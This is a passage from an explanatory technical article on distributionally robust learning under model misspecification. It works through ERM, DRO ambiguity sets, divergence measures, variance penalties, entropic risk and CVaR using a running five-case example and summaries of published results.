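# Distributionally robust learning under model misspecification: regularisation, risk-sensitive objectives and robust inference

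## The ways a learned decision rule can rest on a wrong model

Distributionally robust learning, a branch of statistics, machine learning and operations research, studies how to choose a decision rule when the probability model behind the choice may be wrong. A decision rule turns a case into an action or a prediction, such as a formula for how much stock to order, a classifier that labels photographs, or a policy for treating patients. The learner chooses the rule from data, or from a model of the data, but the rule has to work on cases the learner has never seen, which may not follow the model.

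Three families of methods try to protect the decision rule against errors in the model. The first minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set of candidates. The second gives large losses extra weight or adds a penalty to the average loss. The third changes the inference that produces the model. The methods come from different fields and use different terms, but in some settings they select exactly the same rule.

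### Loss, expected loss and a small example

The loss ℓ(θ, ξ) measures how badly a decision rule θ performs on a case ξ, so lower is better. If cases follow a distribution P, the expected loss E_P[ℓ(θ, ξ)] is the average loss over all cases, weighted by their probability under P. A learner wants to minimise the expected loss under the deployment distribution, which is the distribution of cases that arise once the rule is in use. The learner does not know this distribution and has only a sample, not necessarily drawn from it. The data-generating distribution is the unknown source of the uncorrupted data. The nominal distribution P̂ is the learner's best guess, and the simplest guess is the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each of the n observed cases.

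Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) takes that guess at face value and chooses the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data:

min_θ (1/n) × [ℓ(θ, ξ₁) + … + ℓ(θ, ξₙ)]

Suppose a learner has observed five cases and treats them as equally likely. Rule A has a loss of 2 on every case, and rule B has losses of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks B because its mean loss is 1.6, compared with 2 for A. ERM ignores the variance of the losses, which is 0 for A and 10.24 for B. Many people would still lean towards A, but that preference needs a justification.

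The average loss over these five cases favours B, so any reason to prefer A has to come from doubt about the probabilities. Let p be the true probability of the fifth case. The expected loss of B is 8p, while that of A is 2 whatever p is, so A is better when p exceeds 1/4. The learner estimates p at 1/5, so B is the wrong choice if that estimate is too low by more than five percentage points.

### Four errors

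Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, sort errors by when they occur relative to the decision. The three main errors they list are too few data, a shift after the decision, and contamination before it. They raise a fourth, the wrong model family, when discussing Bayesian statistics.

**Too few data.** A small sample can mislead even when it comes from the right source. Suppose the fifth kind of case has probability 0.3, so that B has an expected loss of 2.4 and A is the right choice. In a sample of five, ERM selects B whenever that case appears at most once, which happens in about 53 per cent of samples. With fifty cases the figure falls to about 22 per cent, and with five hundred it is below 1 per cent. This is the only one of the four errors for which more data are an unqualified remedy.

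**The model family may exclude the true distribution.** Learners often replace the raw data with a parametric model, such as a normal distribution with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 3.2 for the losses of B. That model puts about 31 per cent of its probability on negative losses, which never occur, and about 2.3 per cent on losses of 8 or more, which occur in a fifth of the cases. A million further observations with the same proportions would lead to the same model. The harm depends on the decision. A choice that depends only on the mean is unaffected, because the model has the mean right, but a learner who wants to know how often a loss of 8 or more will occur is wrong by a factor of almost nine.

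Statisticians call a model misspecified when the data-generating distribution lies outside the assumed family. Many writers also use the word for any wrong nominal distribution or objective. Blanchet and colleagues suggest that the problem may be more severe for learners who rely on a model than for those who work from the raw sample. They add that Bayesian statisticians have studied wrong priors far more than wrong likelihoods, possibly because a robust treatment of the likelihood requires infinitely many parameters.

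**A shift after the decision.** The data can be plentiful and clean and the model exact, but the probabilities change between learning and use. The bad case had probability 0.2 when the learner gathered the data and has probability 0.3 where the rule is in use. Someone may be manipulating the inputs to defeat the rule, or the learner may have applied it to a somewhat different population. More data from the old source would only give a more precise estimate of the old probability.

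**Contamination before the decision.** The deployment distribution matches the data-generating one, but something corrupted part of the sample before the learner received it. The 8 may be a typo for 0.8, in which case the mean loss of B is 0.16 and a cautious learner who switched to A would give up most of the available gain. Or a faulty sensor may have recorded several losses of 8 as 0, in which case B is much worse than it looks.

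Shift and contamination both mean that the sample and the deployment cases follow different distributions, but they differ in timing. A shift happens after the learner has chosen a rule, so the learner can only prepare for it, whereas contamination has already happened by then and the sample may hold clues to it. Methods for shifts therefore guard against the least favourable candidate distribution (min-max), while much of robust statistics can be read as a search for the most favourable plausible repair of the data (min-min).

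A learner cannot tell from the five losses alone which error is present. The single loss of 8 could be a fluke, a draw from a heavy-tailed source, an early sign that the population is changing, or a typing mistake. It is a reason to prefer A under some of these explanations and B under others. Any method for deciding which explanation is right relies on an assumption from outside the data.

### The approaches, each in one formula

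Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single nominal distribution with an ambiguity set U, the set of distributions against which the rule must perform well, and chooses the rule whose worst expected loss over the set is lowest:

min_θ max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)]

The inner maximisation can be pictured as the move of an adversary who sees the rule and then picks the worst distribution in U. U is usually a ball around the nominal distribution, U = {Q : D(Q, P̂) ≤ r}, where D measures how far apart two distributions are and r is the radius. Suppose U contains every reweighting of the five cases in which the fifth has probability at most 0.3. The worst expected loss of B is then 2.4, and DRO picks A. If the cap is 0.22, the worst expected loss of B is 1.76, and DRO picks B, as ERM does. The decision therefore depends heavily on the radius, and choosing the radius is a separate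 problem.

A risk-sensitive objective keeps the nominal distribution and changes the way the learner sums up the losses. A risk functional ρ takes the place of the mean:

min_θ ρ(ℓ(θ, ξ)), with ξ drawn from P̂

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, is one such functional. With α = 1/5, it equals 8 for B and 2 for A. Another is the entropic risk, (1/η) log E[exp(η × loss)], an average that gives large losses more weight as η grows. A learner who has no doubt about the probabilities may still use either one because they dislike large losses.

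Regularisation keeps both the nominal distribution and the mean, and adds a penalty R with a weight λ:

min_θ E_P̂[ℓ(θ, ξ)] + λ × R(θ)

The penalty may measure the size of the rule's parameters or the spread of its losses. If R is the standard deviation of the loss, the penalty is 3.2λ for B and zero for A, so A has the lower penalised loss once λ exceeds 0.125.

The remaining approach intervenes earlier. Let T stand for the rule of inference that turns the data into a distribution:

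min_θ E_{T(data)}[ℓ(θ, ξ)]

In ERM, T returns the empirical distribution. In ordinary parametric statistics it returns the best-fitting member of the family, and in Bayesian statistics it returns the posterior predictive, which averages the members weighted by their posterior probability. A robust T might give less weight to outlying observations or update the posterior more slowly. A crude version that discards the most extreme loss would leave B with a mean of 0, and B would beat A by more than before. The other formulas, with the settings above, favour A. They protect against a shift in the distribution, whereas discarding the extreme loss protects against errors in the data, such as a typing mistake, so learners with different concerns can reasonably choose differently from the same five numbers.

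### Where the methods come from

The worst-case criterion is older than its uses in machine learning. Between 1939 and 1950 the mathematician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule, which ranks decisions by their worst outcome and treats the choice as a game against nature. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the distributional version to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a seller who must order stock before demand is known. Scarf assumed only the mean and variance of demand and looked for the order that did best under the worst distribution with those two values. In statistics, Peter Huber proposed in 1964 that most observations come from the distribution of interest and a small fraction from an arbitrary other one, and he looked for estimators whose error stays limited under any such mixture. Engineers meanwhile developed robust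 control, the design of controllers that keep working when the parameters of the controlled system vary, and the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent later applied its techniques to policy decisions based on doubtful economic models. Robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and protects against every parameter value in a set, began with a 1973 paper by Allen Soyster but received little attention until the late 1990s. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a decision theory in which a person with several candidate distributions in mind ranks actions by their lowest expected utility.

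Researchers have since brought these strands together. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) covers DRO alongside robust optimisation, risk aversion and regularisation.

Early work on DRO mostly followed Scarf and described the ambiguity set by moments, such as the mean and the variance. Such sets are often convenient to compute with, but they are coarse. The losses of rule B have the same mean and variance as the bell curve above and as a fair coin toss between −1.6 and 4.8, yet a learner who has seen four zeros and an eight has no reason to prepare for that coin toss. Estimating the moments more precisely does not help because, as Blanchet and colleagues point out, the set keeps distributions far from the nominal one even when the tolerance on the moments is close to zero. In the 2010s researchers therefore turned to sets that contain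 every distribution within some radius of a reference distribution. Such a set shrinks to the reference distribution alone as the radius goes to zero, but defining it requires choosing how to measure distance between distributions.

### Three measures of distance

**φ-divergences** compare two distributions through their likelihood ratio, the factor by which Q raises or lowers the probability that P̂ gives to each case. Let φ be a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The divergence is the average of φ over this ratio:

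D_φ(Q, P̂) = E_P̂[φ(dQ/dP̂)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, and the chi-square divergence uses φ(s) = (s − 1)². Both are infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under P̂. When P̂ is the empirical distribution, an adversary with a KL or chi-square budget can therefore only reweight the observed cases. Total variation uses φ(s) = ½|s − 1| and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P̂ give to any event. In its general form, it never exceeds 1, even when the two distributions have no cases in common.

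**The Wasserstein distance** works on the cases themselves. Picture P̂ and Q as two piles of sand. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each place in the first pile to each place in the second, and the distance is the average journey under the cheapest plan:

W(Q, P̂) = min over transport plans of E[distance between origin and destination]

A Wasserstein constraint lets an adversary move probability mass from observed cases to places where the learner has no data, but it limits the total mass moved, weighted by the distance of each move.

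**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** starts from a kernel k(x, y), a score for how similar two cases are. The kernel defines a family of test functions, and MMD is the largest gap between the averages of any one test function, of limited size, under Q and under P̂. For calculation there is a shorter form. If X and X′ are independent draws from Q, and Y and Y′ independent draws from P̂, then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

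The Wasserstein distance and total variation fit the same pattern with other test functions. The Wasserstein distance uses functions that change no faster than the distance between cases, and total variation uses functions with values between −½ and ½.

A simple example shows how much these definitions differ. Let P̂ put probability one half on 0 and one half on 10. Let Q be the same distribution with both points moved 0.1 to the right, as a slightly miscalibrated instrument might move them. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, so Q is close to P̂ by that measure, but the KL and chi-square divergences are infinite because Q puts all its probability on values that have probability zero under P̂. The table includes two other choices of Q, one that only changes the weights and one that mixes in a rare outlier. The MMD column uses the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2).

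| Q | KL | Chi-square | Total variation | Wasserstein | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points moved: 0.5 on 0.1, 0.5 on 10.1 | infinite | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Weights changed: 0.6 on 0, 0.4 on 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Outlier added: 0.495 on 0, 0.495 on 10, 0.01 on 1,000 | infinite | infinite | 0.01 | 9.95 | 0.012 |

The distribution closest to P̂ is the reweighted one under KL and chi-square, the shifted one under Wasserstein, and the one with the outlier under total variation and MMD. If the outlier moves from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the Wasserstein distance grows to about 10,000. MMD stays at 0.012 because the Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, which limits how much one per cent of the mass can contribute.

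The order of the arguments also matters because KL is not symmetric, and Kuhn and colleagues define a separate ambiguity set for each direction. For the distribution with the outlier, KL(Q, P̂) is infinite but KL(P̂, Q) is only about 0.01. A ball in the second direction therefore allows cases that the learner has never observed.

The choice of distance determines whether the adversary can raise rule A's expected loss. A has a loss of 2 on all five observed cases, so its expected loss is exactly 2 under every reweighting of them, however large the radius. A therefore looks perfectly safe under KL or chi-square, which allow only such reweightings, even if it does badly on a sixth kind of case that is not in the sample. A Wasserstein ball around the data can include distributions that put weight on that case, if the radius is large enough.

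## Worst cases over reweighted data, and the variance penalty

Since a KL or chi-square ball around the empirical distribution allows only reweightings of the observed cases, the adversary has just n numbers to choose. Let wᵢ be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the original weight 1/n of case i, and let ℓᵢ be the loss of the rule on that case. The worst expected loss over a ball of radius δ is

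max_w (1/n) × [w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ]

where the factors must average 1, none may be negative, and the average of φ(wᵢ) may not exceed δ.

When the radius of the ball is small, the worst-case mean loss is close to the ordinary mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. DRO with such a ball is therefore nearly the same as regularisation that penalises this standard deviation.

### Deriving the penalty

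Suppose φ is smooth near 1, with φ(1) = φ′(1) = 0 and φ″(1) > 0. The condition on φ′ costs nothing, because adding a multiple of t − 1 to φ leaves every divergence unchanged. Write wᵢ = 1 + uᵢ, so that the uᵢ average zero. For small u, φ(1 + u) is approximately φ″(1)u²/2, and the adversary's budget becomes a limit on the mean square of the changes:

average of uᵢ² ≤ 2δ/φ″(1)

The adversary's gain over the mean loss m is the average of uᵢℓᵢ. Since the uᵢ average zero, this equals the average of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − m). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two quantities is at most the product of their root mean squares, so the gain is at most √(2δ/φ″(1)) times the standard deviation of the losses. The adversary reaches this limit by making uᵢ proportional to ℓᵢ − m, which raises the weight of cases with above-average losses and lowers the weight of the rest. For bounded losses, therefore,

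worst expected loss = mean + √(2δ × Var/φ″(1)) + O(δ)

where O(δ) stands for an error that shrinks at least in proportion to δ. Blanchet and colleagues state the same result, but the informal derivation they print puts the factor √δ into both the change in the weights and its variance, and so counts it twice.

We can compute the effect for rule B, whose losses are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8, using φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2, which is half the chi-square function used earlier and has φ″(1) = 1. B has a mean loss of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 3.2, so its worst expected loss is 1.6 + 3.2√(2δ). Rule A stays at 2 and becomes preferable once √(2δ) exceeds 0.125, at δ ≈ 0.0078. At that radius the adversary has raised the probability of the bad case from 0.20 to 0.25, the break-even value found earlier. A penalty on the standard deviation also switched the choice from B to A at a weight of 0.125.

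KL also has φ″(1) = 1 and gives almost the same answer for small balls, with the switch to A at δ ≈ 0.0074. The results differ more for larger balls. At δ = 0.1, the worst expected loss of B is 3.03 under the halved chi-square and 3.16 under KL.

### What happens when a weight reaches zero

The derivation ignored the constraint that weights cannot be negative. As the radius grows, the weight on the case with the lowest loss reaches zero first. With the quadratic φ, the formula is exact until then, that is, as long as the lowest loss is at most 1/√(2δ) standard deviations below the mean. For B, this condition holds up to δ = 2. At that radius, all the weight is on the bad case and the worst expected loss is 8, so a larger radius changes nothing.

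The formula breaks down at a smaller δ for a rule whose unusual losses are low. Suppose rule C has a loss of 2 on four cases and 0 on the fifth. C is never worse than A and sometimes better, so no one should prefer A. C's mean loss is 1.6 and its standard deviation is 0.8, so the formula gives 1.6 + 0.8√(2δ), which exceeds 2 once δ is above 0.125. A learner who penalises the standard deviation directly, with a weight above 0.5, would therefore choose A over C. The true worst case never exceeds 2, because at δ = 0.125 the adversary has already moved all the weight off the zero-loss case. Reaching the formula's value of 2.4 at δ = 0.5 would require giving that case a probability of −0.2, which is impossible.

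The variance counts deviations below the mean as heavily as those above it, and DRO would do the same if negative weights were allowed. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, bound the resulting gap between the formula and the worst case. For the quadratic φ and losses that span a range M, the formula never understates the worst case and overstates it by at most 2Mδ. They also show that for large samples, with high probability, the formula is exact simultaneously for all rules whose losses vary enough.

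### Convexity and training by reweighting

Banning negative weights also makes optimisation easier. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, and an algorithm that moves downhill on such a function cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. If the loss is convex in θ, so is any weighted average of losses with fixed non-negative weights. The maximum of a collection of convex functions is also convex, so the worst expected loss is convex at every radius.

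The standard deviation is often not convex. Duchi and Namkoong plot it for the loss |θ − x|, with x equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. It is 0.75 at θ = 0, falls to 0.71 at θ = ±0.25, and stays at 1.41 for every θ beyond ±2. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil had earlier proposed minimising the mean plus a penalty of this kind and proved guarantees for it, but noted that it was unclear how to solve the problem. DRO replaces it with a problem that standard methods can solve. The two objectives cannot agree everywhere, because some weight must have reached zero over any interval where the penalised mean is not convex.

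Training also has a simple form. If w* are the worst factors for the current rule, the gradient of the worst expected loss, meaning the direction in which it rises fastest, is

(1/n) × [w₁*∇ℓ₁ + … + wₙ*∇ℓₙ]

At each step, the learner computes the current losses, finds the worst-case weights, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted losses. Finding the weights takes little more work than sorting the losses. Because the weights are recomputed each time, a case loses influence as the rule improves on it. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the DRO framework also covers AdaBoost, a 1997 algorithm that builds a classifier in rounds and reweights the cases in each one.

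### A radius that shrinks as the sample grows

Duchi and Namkoong (2016) set the radius to ρ/n, where the constant ρ reflects how much confidence the learner wants. The penalty becomes √(2ρ × Var/n), which is of the same order as the sampling error of the mean loss. If ρ = 0.5 and larger samples keep the proportions of the original five cases, the learner chooses A with up to 60 observations and B from 65 onwards, because by then the radius has fallen below 0.0078. This version of DRO guards against small samples, but once the sample is large it offers almost no protection against a later change in the population.

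Its guarantee compares the chosen rule with the best compromise between mean and variance. With high probability, and for bounded losses,

expected loss of the DRO rule ≤ min_θ { E[ℓ(θ, ξ)] + 2√(2ρ × Var/n) } + constant × ρ/n

If some rule has both a nearly optimal expected loss and very little variance, the DRO rule's expected loss is within about 1/n of the optimum, whereas the usual guarantee for ERM is of order 1/√n.

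Duchi and Namkoong construct an example in which ERM and the DRO rule perform differently. The data take the value 0 with probability 1/√n, and −1 and 1 with equal probability otherwise. The loss is |θ − x| − |x|, so the best choice is θ = 0, which has a loss of 0 on every case. ERM chooses 1 or −1 whenever that value makes up a majority of the sample. For n of at least 20, ERM's expected loss exceeds the optimum by at least 1/√n with probability at least 0.088. The DRO rule's expected loss is within 45 log n/n of the optimum with probability at least 1 − 4/n.

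They call the example contrived, and two features support that description. The term |x| does not depend on θ, so subtracting it leaves ERM unchanged but makes the loss of the best choice constant. Also, 45 log n/n drops below 1/√n only when n exceeds about 300,000, so the theorem proves a faster rate but no advantage at ordinary sample sizes.

They acknowledge that their simulation also favours the method. It has 50 parameters, and the parameter values that minimise the expected loss also give the loss zero variance. Over 1,200 repetitions with 100 observations each and noise of ±1, the average excess loss was 0.042 for ERM and 0.0076 for DRO. With 500 observations, it was 0.0084 for ERM and practically zero for DRO. They report that in classification problems DRO did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones.

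DRO cannot outperform ERM on every problem. In smooth problems with a unique optimum, Duchi and Namkoong find that the DRO estimate has the same large-sample variance as the ERM estimate but is biased towards rules with less variable losses. This bias adds a term proportional to ρ/n to the expected loss. It disappears if the standard deviation of the loss is flat around the optimum, as in linear regression with a correct model and normally distributed noise. ERM is already essentially optimal in that case, and DRO matches it in the limit.

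Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extend the variance expansion to any smooth φ and to some kinds of dependent data. They show that, for a suitable ρ, the lowest worst-case loss is a confidence bound on the lowest achievable expected loss. Henry Lam obtained similar expansions at the same time for KL and for empirical likelihood, an older statistical method that builds confidence regions by reweighting the observations.

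### A fixed radius and hidden subpopulations

If the radius stays at 0.1 however many cases the learner collects, A beats B at every sample size. Fixing the radius changes the aim from finding the best rule for the data-generating distribution to finding one that holds up when the mix of cases is different. The learner might want this because the rule will serve a group that was a small part of the data.

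If a group makes up a share α of the population, any case is at most 1/α times as probable within the group as in the whole population. With φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2, the divergence of the group's distribution from the population's is then at most (1/α − 1)/2. A ball with that radius contains the distribution of every group of share α or more, labelled or not. The required radius is 2 for a fifth of the population, 4.5 for a tenth and 49.5 for a hundredth. With n = 1,000, a radius of 0.5/n is guaranteed to cover a group only if it makes up at least 99.9 per cent of the population.

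Balls this large lie far outside the range of the variance formula. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use an exact expression instead, which for the quadratic φ is

worst expected loss = min_η { η + √(1 + 2δ) × √E[(ℓ − η)₊²] }

Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so a case whose loss is below the threshold η contributes nothing. For B at δ = 0.1, the best η is about −5.6, which is below every loss, so every case contributes and the expression reduces to the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. A larger radius raises η into the range of the losses, and the objective then depends only on the cases with losses above η. Conditional value at risk, covered in the next section, also focuses on the largest losses.

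When groups differ, stronger protection against the worst case moves the estimate from the average towards a compromise between the extremes. Suppose 90 per cent of the population is centred on 0 and 10 per cent on 10, and the learner wants the single number with the lowest squared error. ERM converges to 1. Duchi and Namkoong show, using conditional value at risk, that as the protected fraction shrinks to zero, the estimate tends to the point that minimises the greatest distance to any group centre. In this example that point is 5. The learner needs no group labels, but the majority's squared bias rises from 1 to 25.

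Protecting against more extreme reweighting can also require more data. The 2018 paper uses functions φ that grow like t^k, with k = 2 giving the chi-square case. A smaller k penalises extreme reweighting less, which makes the ball larger. For k of 2 or more, the error in minimising the worst expected loss shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. Matching lower bounds show that no other method can improve on this rate in general, because the worst case may depend on events that a sample rarely contains.

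### Experiments with rare and difficult cases

Duchi and Namkoong tested the fixed-radius method on a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits in which they replaced between 0 and 10 per cent of the images with typed digits. They trained a linear classifier on features from a small neural network, without information about which images were typed. The table gives percentage error rates on typed digits, with a radius of 50 for DRO. By the calculation above, a ball of that radius includes every group that makes up more than about 1 per cent of the data.

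| Typed share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO | Digit 6, ERM | Digit 6, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 | 35.63 | 38.39 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 | 21.06 | 14.27 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 | 1.77 | 0.39 |

DRO's gains on typed digits come with very little loss on handwritten ones, where the error rises by 0.1 to 0.2 points at most and stays below 1 per cent. The gains vary by digit: with 1 per cent typed images, DRO nearly halves the error on the digit 9 but leaves the digit 6 unchanged. Starting from ERM with no typed images, adding 60 of them to the training data (the 0.1 per cent row) helps far more than switching to DRO.

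An experiment on predicting crime rates in 2,118 communities compared DRO regression with the standard penalties on parameter size, over 50 random splits of the data. DRO's median error was similar or slightly higher, but its largest errors were much smaller. As the radius grew, the median error rose slowly and the maximum fell, as the theory predicts.

A third experiment, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, is harder to interpret. It measured how often the correct breed was among the classifier's five best guesses. On the hardest breed, this rose from 3 per cent with ERM to 17 per cent with DRO, but the average over all breeds also rose, from 28 to 38 per cent. A method that gives up average performance to protect the worst cases should not improve the average. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the smaller radii acted as ordinary regularisation, in which case part of the gain on hard breeds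 may not come from protecting subpopulations.

### Cases the data do not contain

In the first row of the digit table, the adversary has no typed images to reweight. DRO lowers the overall error by about half a point but raises the error on the digit 6 by almost three points. Any gain must come from handwritten digits that are difficult in the same way as typed ones, and the method does not ensure that such digits exist.

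Reweighting the training data can sometimes help a group that is absent from it. In a simulation by Duchi and Namkoong, the relation between inputs and outcome changed gradually along a hidden scale from 0 to 1, and the test group sat exactly at 0, which never occurred in training. They chose the radius and the exponent k using 100 extra cases from the middle of the scale, and the resulting rule did well on the unseen group with little loss in average performance. The training data contained cases close to that group, so giving more weight to the difficult ones improved the rule for that group. Reweighting would not help a group with no near neighbours in the sample, even with a larger radius.

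Reweighting also relies on the losses being informative. If a large loss comes from a typing error, the adversary gives that case more weight, whereas methods from robust statistics would give it less. If a deep network fits every training case almost perfectly, the losses are all close to zero and reweighting them hardly changes the objective.

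## Risk-sensitive objectives and the worst cases they imply

A ball gives the adversary a fixed budget and charges nothing for spending it. Suppose instead that the adversary may choose any distribution Q, but pays a price of 1/η for each unit of KL divergence from the nominal distribution P̂. The adversary then looks for the Q that maximises

E_Q[ℓ] − KL(Q, P̂)/η

The maximum equals the entropic risk of the rule, (1/η) log E_P̂[exp(ηℓ)]. A learner who minimises entropic risk therefore chooses the same rule as one who optimises against this adversary, although the formula uses only the nominal distribution.

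### The tilted distribution

To prove the equality, let Q_η be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to exp(ηℓ):

dQ_η/dP̂ = exp(ηℓ) / E_P̂[exp(ηℓ)]

Take any Q with a finite KL divergence from P̂. The definition of KL gives

KL(Q, Q_η) = KL(Q, P̂) − η E_Q[ℓ] + log E_P̂[exp(ηℓ)]

Dividing by η and rearranging,

E_Q[ℓ] − KL(Q, P̂)/η = (1/η) log E_P̂[exp(ηℓ)] − KL(Q, Q_η)/η

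Only the last term on the right depends on Q. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the left side is largest at Q = Q_η, where it equals the entropic risk. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* that this result is a special case of the Donsker–Varadhan formula in probability theory.

Entropic risk is also a form of regularisation. Setting Q = P̂ in the same identity shows that it equals the mean loss plus KL(P̂, Q_η)/η, a penalty that is zero when all losses are equal.

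The table shows the calculation for rule B, which has losses of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8.

| η | Probability of the bad case under Q_η | Expected loss under Q_η | Price paid | Entropic risk | Mean + η × Var/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 2.17 | 0.30 | 1.88 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 2.86 | 0.67 | 2.19 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 7.45 | 2.53 | 4.92 | 4.16 |

Rule A has an entropic risk of 2 at every η, so it becomes preferable once η exceeds about 0.07. At that point Q_η gives the bad case a probability of 0.30, which is above the break-even value of 0.25. The expected loss of B under Q_η is 2.44, and subtracting the adversary's penalty of 0.44 gives B an entropic risk of 2, the same as A's.

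The last column comes from expanding the logarithm for small η. To first order, entropic risk is the mean plus η/2 times the variance. Li and colleagues give the weight as η, without the half. The approximation is too low for B at these values of η because it ignores the skew of the losses towards large values. At η = 2 it is far too high, giving 11.84 when the true entropic risk is 7.20. Entropic risk never exceeds the largest loss, which is 8.

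### From a price to a ball

The duality also gives the worst case over a KL ball. Write ent(η) for the entropic risk of a rule at η. For every Q within a radius δ of P̂, and for every η,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ ent(η) + KL(Q, P̂)/η ≤ ent(η) + δ/η

The adversary reaches this bound at the value of η for which KL(Q_η, P̂) is exactly δ. Then Q_η lies in the ball and both inequalities become equalities. The worst expected loss over the ball is therefore

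min_{η > 0} { ent(η) + δ/η }

For B with δ = 0.1, the minimum is at η ≈ 0.12. The entropic risk there is 2.33 and the δ/η term is 0.83, which add up to the worst case of 3.16 given in the previous section. If δ exceeds log 5 ≈ 1.61, the adversary can put all the weight on the bad case, and the worst expected loss is 8. Replacing ent(η) with the mean plus η × Var/2 and minimising over η gives mean + √(2δ × Var), which is the earlier formula for small balls.

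A fixed penalty on KL divergence and a fixed radius can still lead to different choices. At η = 0.05, entropic risk favours B, with 1.88 against 2 for A. The tilted distribution for B is then at a KL divergence of 0.0148 from P̂. If a learner instead uses 0.0148 as the radius of a ball, the worst expected loss is 2.17 for B and 2 for A, so the learner chooses A. The choices differ because the adversary can move the full radius against any rule when the constraint is a ball, but under a penalty the distance it moves depends on how much it can raise the expected loss. Against A, whose losses are all equal, the penalised adversary stays at P̂.

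If the loss is convex in θ and θ ranges over a convex set, the rule that minimises entropic risk at η also minimises the worst expected loss over the KL ball whose radius is KL(Q_η, P̂) evaluated at that rule. *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (Ramezani and Englard, 2025) applies entropic risk to the training of generative models. It states the duality correctly but describes it as a worst case over all reweightings with bounded KL, which holds only if the bound changes with η and with the problem.

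### Conditional value at risk as a cap on the weights

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corresponds to a simpler restriction on the adversary, who may choose any distribution Q that makes no case more than 1/α times as probable as it is under P̂. The expected loss is largest when Q multiplies the probabilities of the cases with the largest losses by 1/α until they add up to 1. These cases have total probability α under P̂, so the worst expected loss is their average loss, which is the CVaR.

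For B with α = 0.4, the cap is 2.5, so the probability of the bad case rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the CVaR is 4. With α = 0.8, the cap is 1.25, so the probability of the bad case rises to 0.25, which is the break-even probability, and A and B tie.

For calculation, there is an equivalent minimum over a threshold γ:

CVaR = min_γ { γ + E_P̂[(ℓ − γ)₊]/α }

It follows from the cap because, for any γ, E_Q[ℓ] is at most γ + E_Q[(ℓ − γ)₊], and the cap limits the second term to at most E_P̂[(ℓ − γ)₊]/α. The resulting bound on E_Q[ℓ] is smallest when γ is the value at risk, the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most α.

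The distribution of every hidden group that makes up a share α of the population satisfies this cap, so CVaR at level α is an upper bound on each such group's expected loss. The chi-square ball that covers the same groups also contains distributions that exceed the cap, so its worst case is at least as high.

### Which objectives have an ambiguity set

CVaR is one member of a large class. On a fixed list of n cases, a risk functional ρ assigns a number to each vector of n losses. Philippe Artzner and colleagues, writing in the late 1990s about financial risk, called a functional coherent if it satisfies these conditions:

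- If one rule has a loss at least as large as another's on every case, its risk is at least as large.
- Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.
- The risk of a mixture of two loss vectors is at most the same mixture of their risks.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.

The dual theorem states that ρ is coherent exactly when there is a set U of distributions such that

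ρ(ℓ) = max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[ℓ]

It is easy to check that every such maximum is coherent. For the other direction, the mixture condition makes ρ convex, so ρ is the maximum of the functions below it that are linear plus a constant. The scaling condition removes the constants. The condition on larger losses makes the coefficients of the linear functions non-negative, and the condition on added constants makes them sum to 1, so they are probabilities. With infinitely many cases, the theorem also needs a continuity condition.

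DRO with a fixed ambiguity set is thus the same method as minimising a coherent risk functional. The theorem also shows which objectives have no ambiguity set. Penalising the standard deviation with a weight above 0.5 ranks A above rule C, although C is never worse than A. This violates the condition on larger losses, so no set of probability distributions can reproduce the penalised objective.

Entropic risk satisfies every condition except scaling. At η = 0.1, doubling the losses of B more than doubles its entropic risk, from 2.19 to 5.83. The choice between rules can therefore depend on the unit of measurement. At η = 0.05 a learner prefers B, but if the same losses are measured in units half as large and η is unchanged, the learner prefers A, which has a risk of 4 compared with 4.38 for B. Halving η restores the preference for B.

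Functionals that satisfy the other three conditions are called convex. In the proof, dropping the scaling condition means that the constants remain, and the representation becomes

ρ(ℓ) = max_Q { E_Q[ℓ] − c(Q) }

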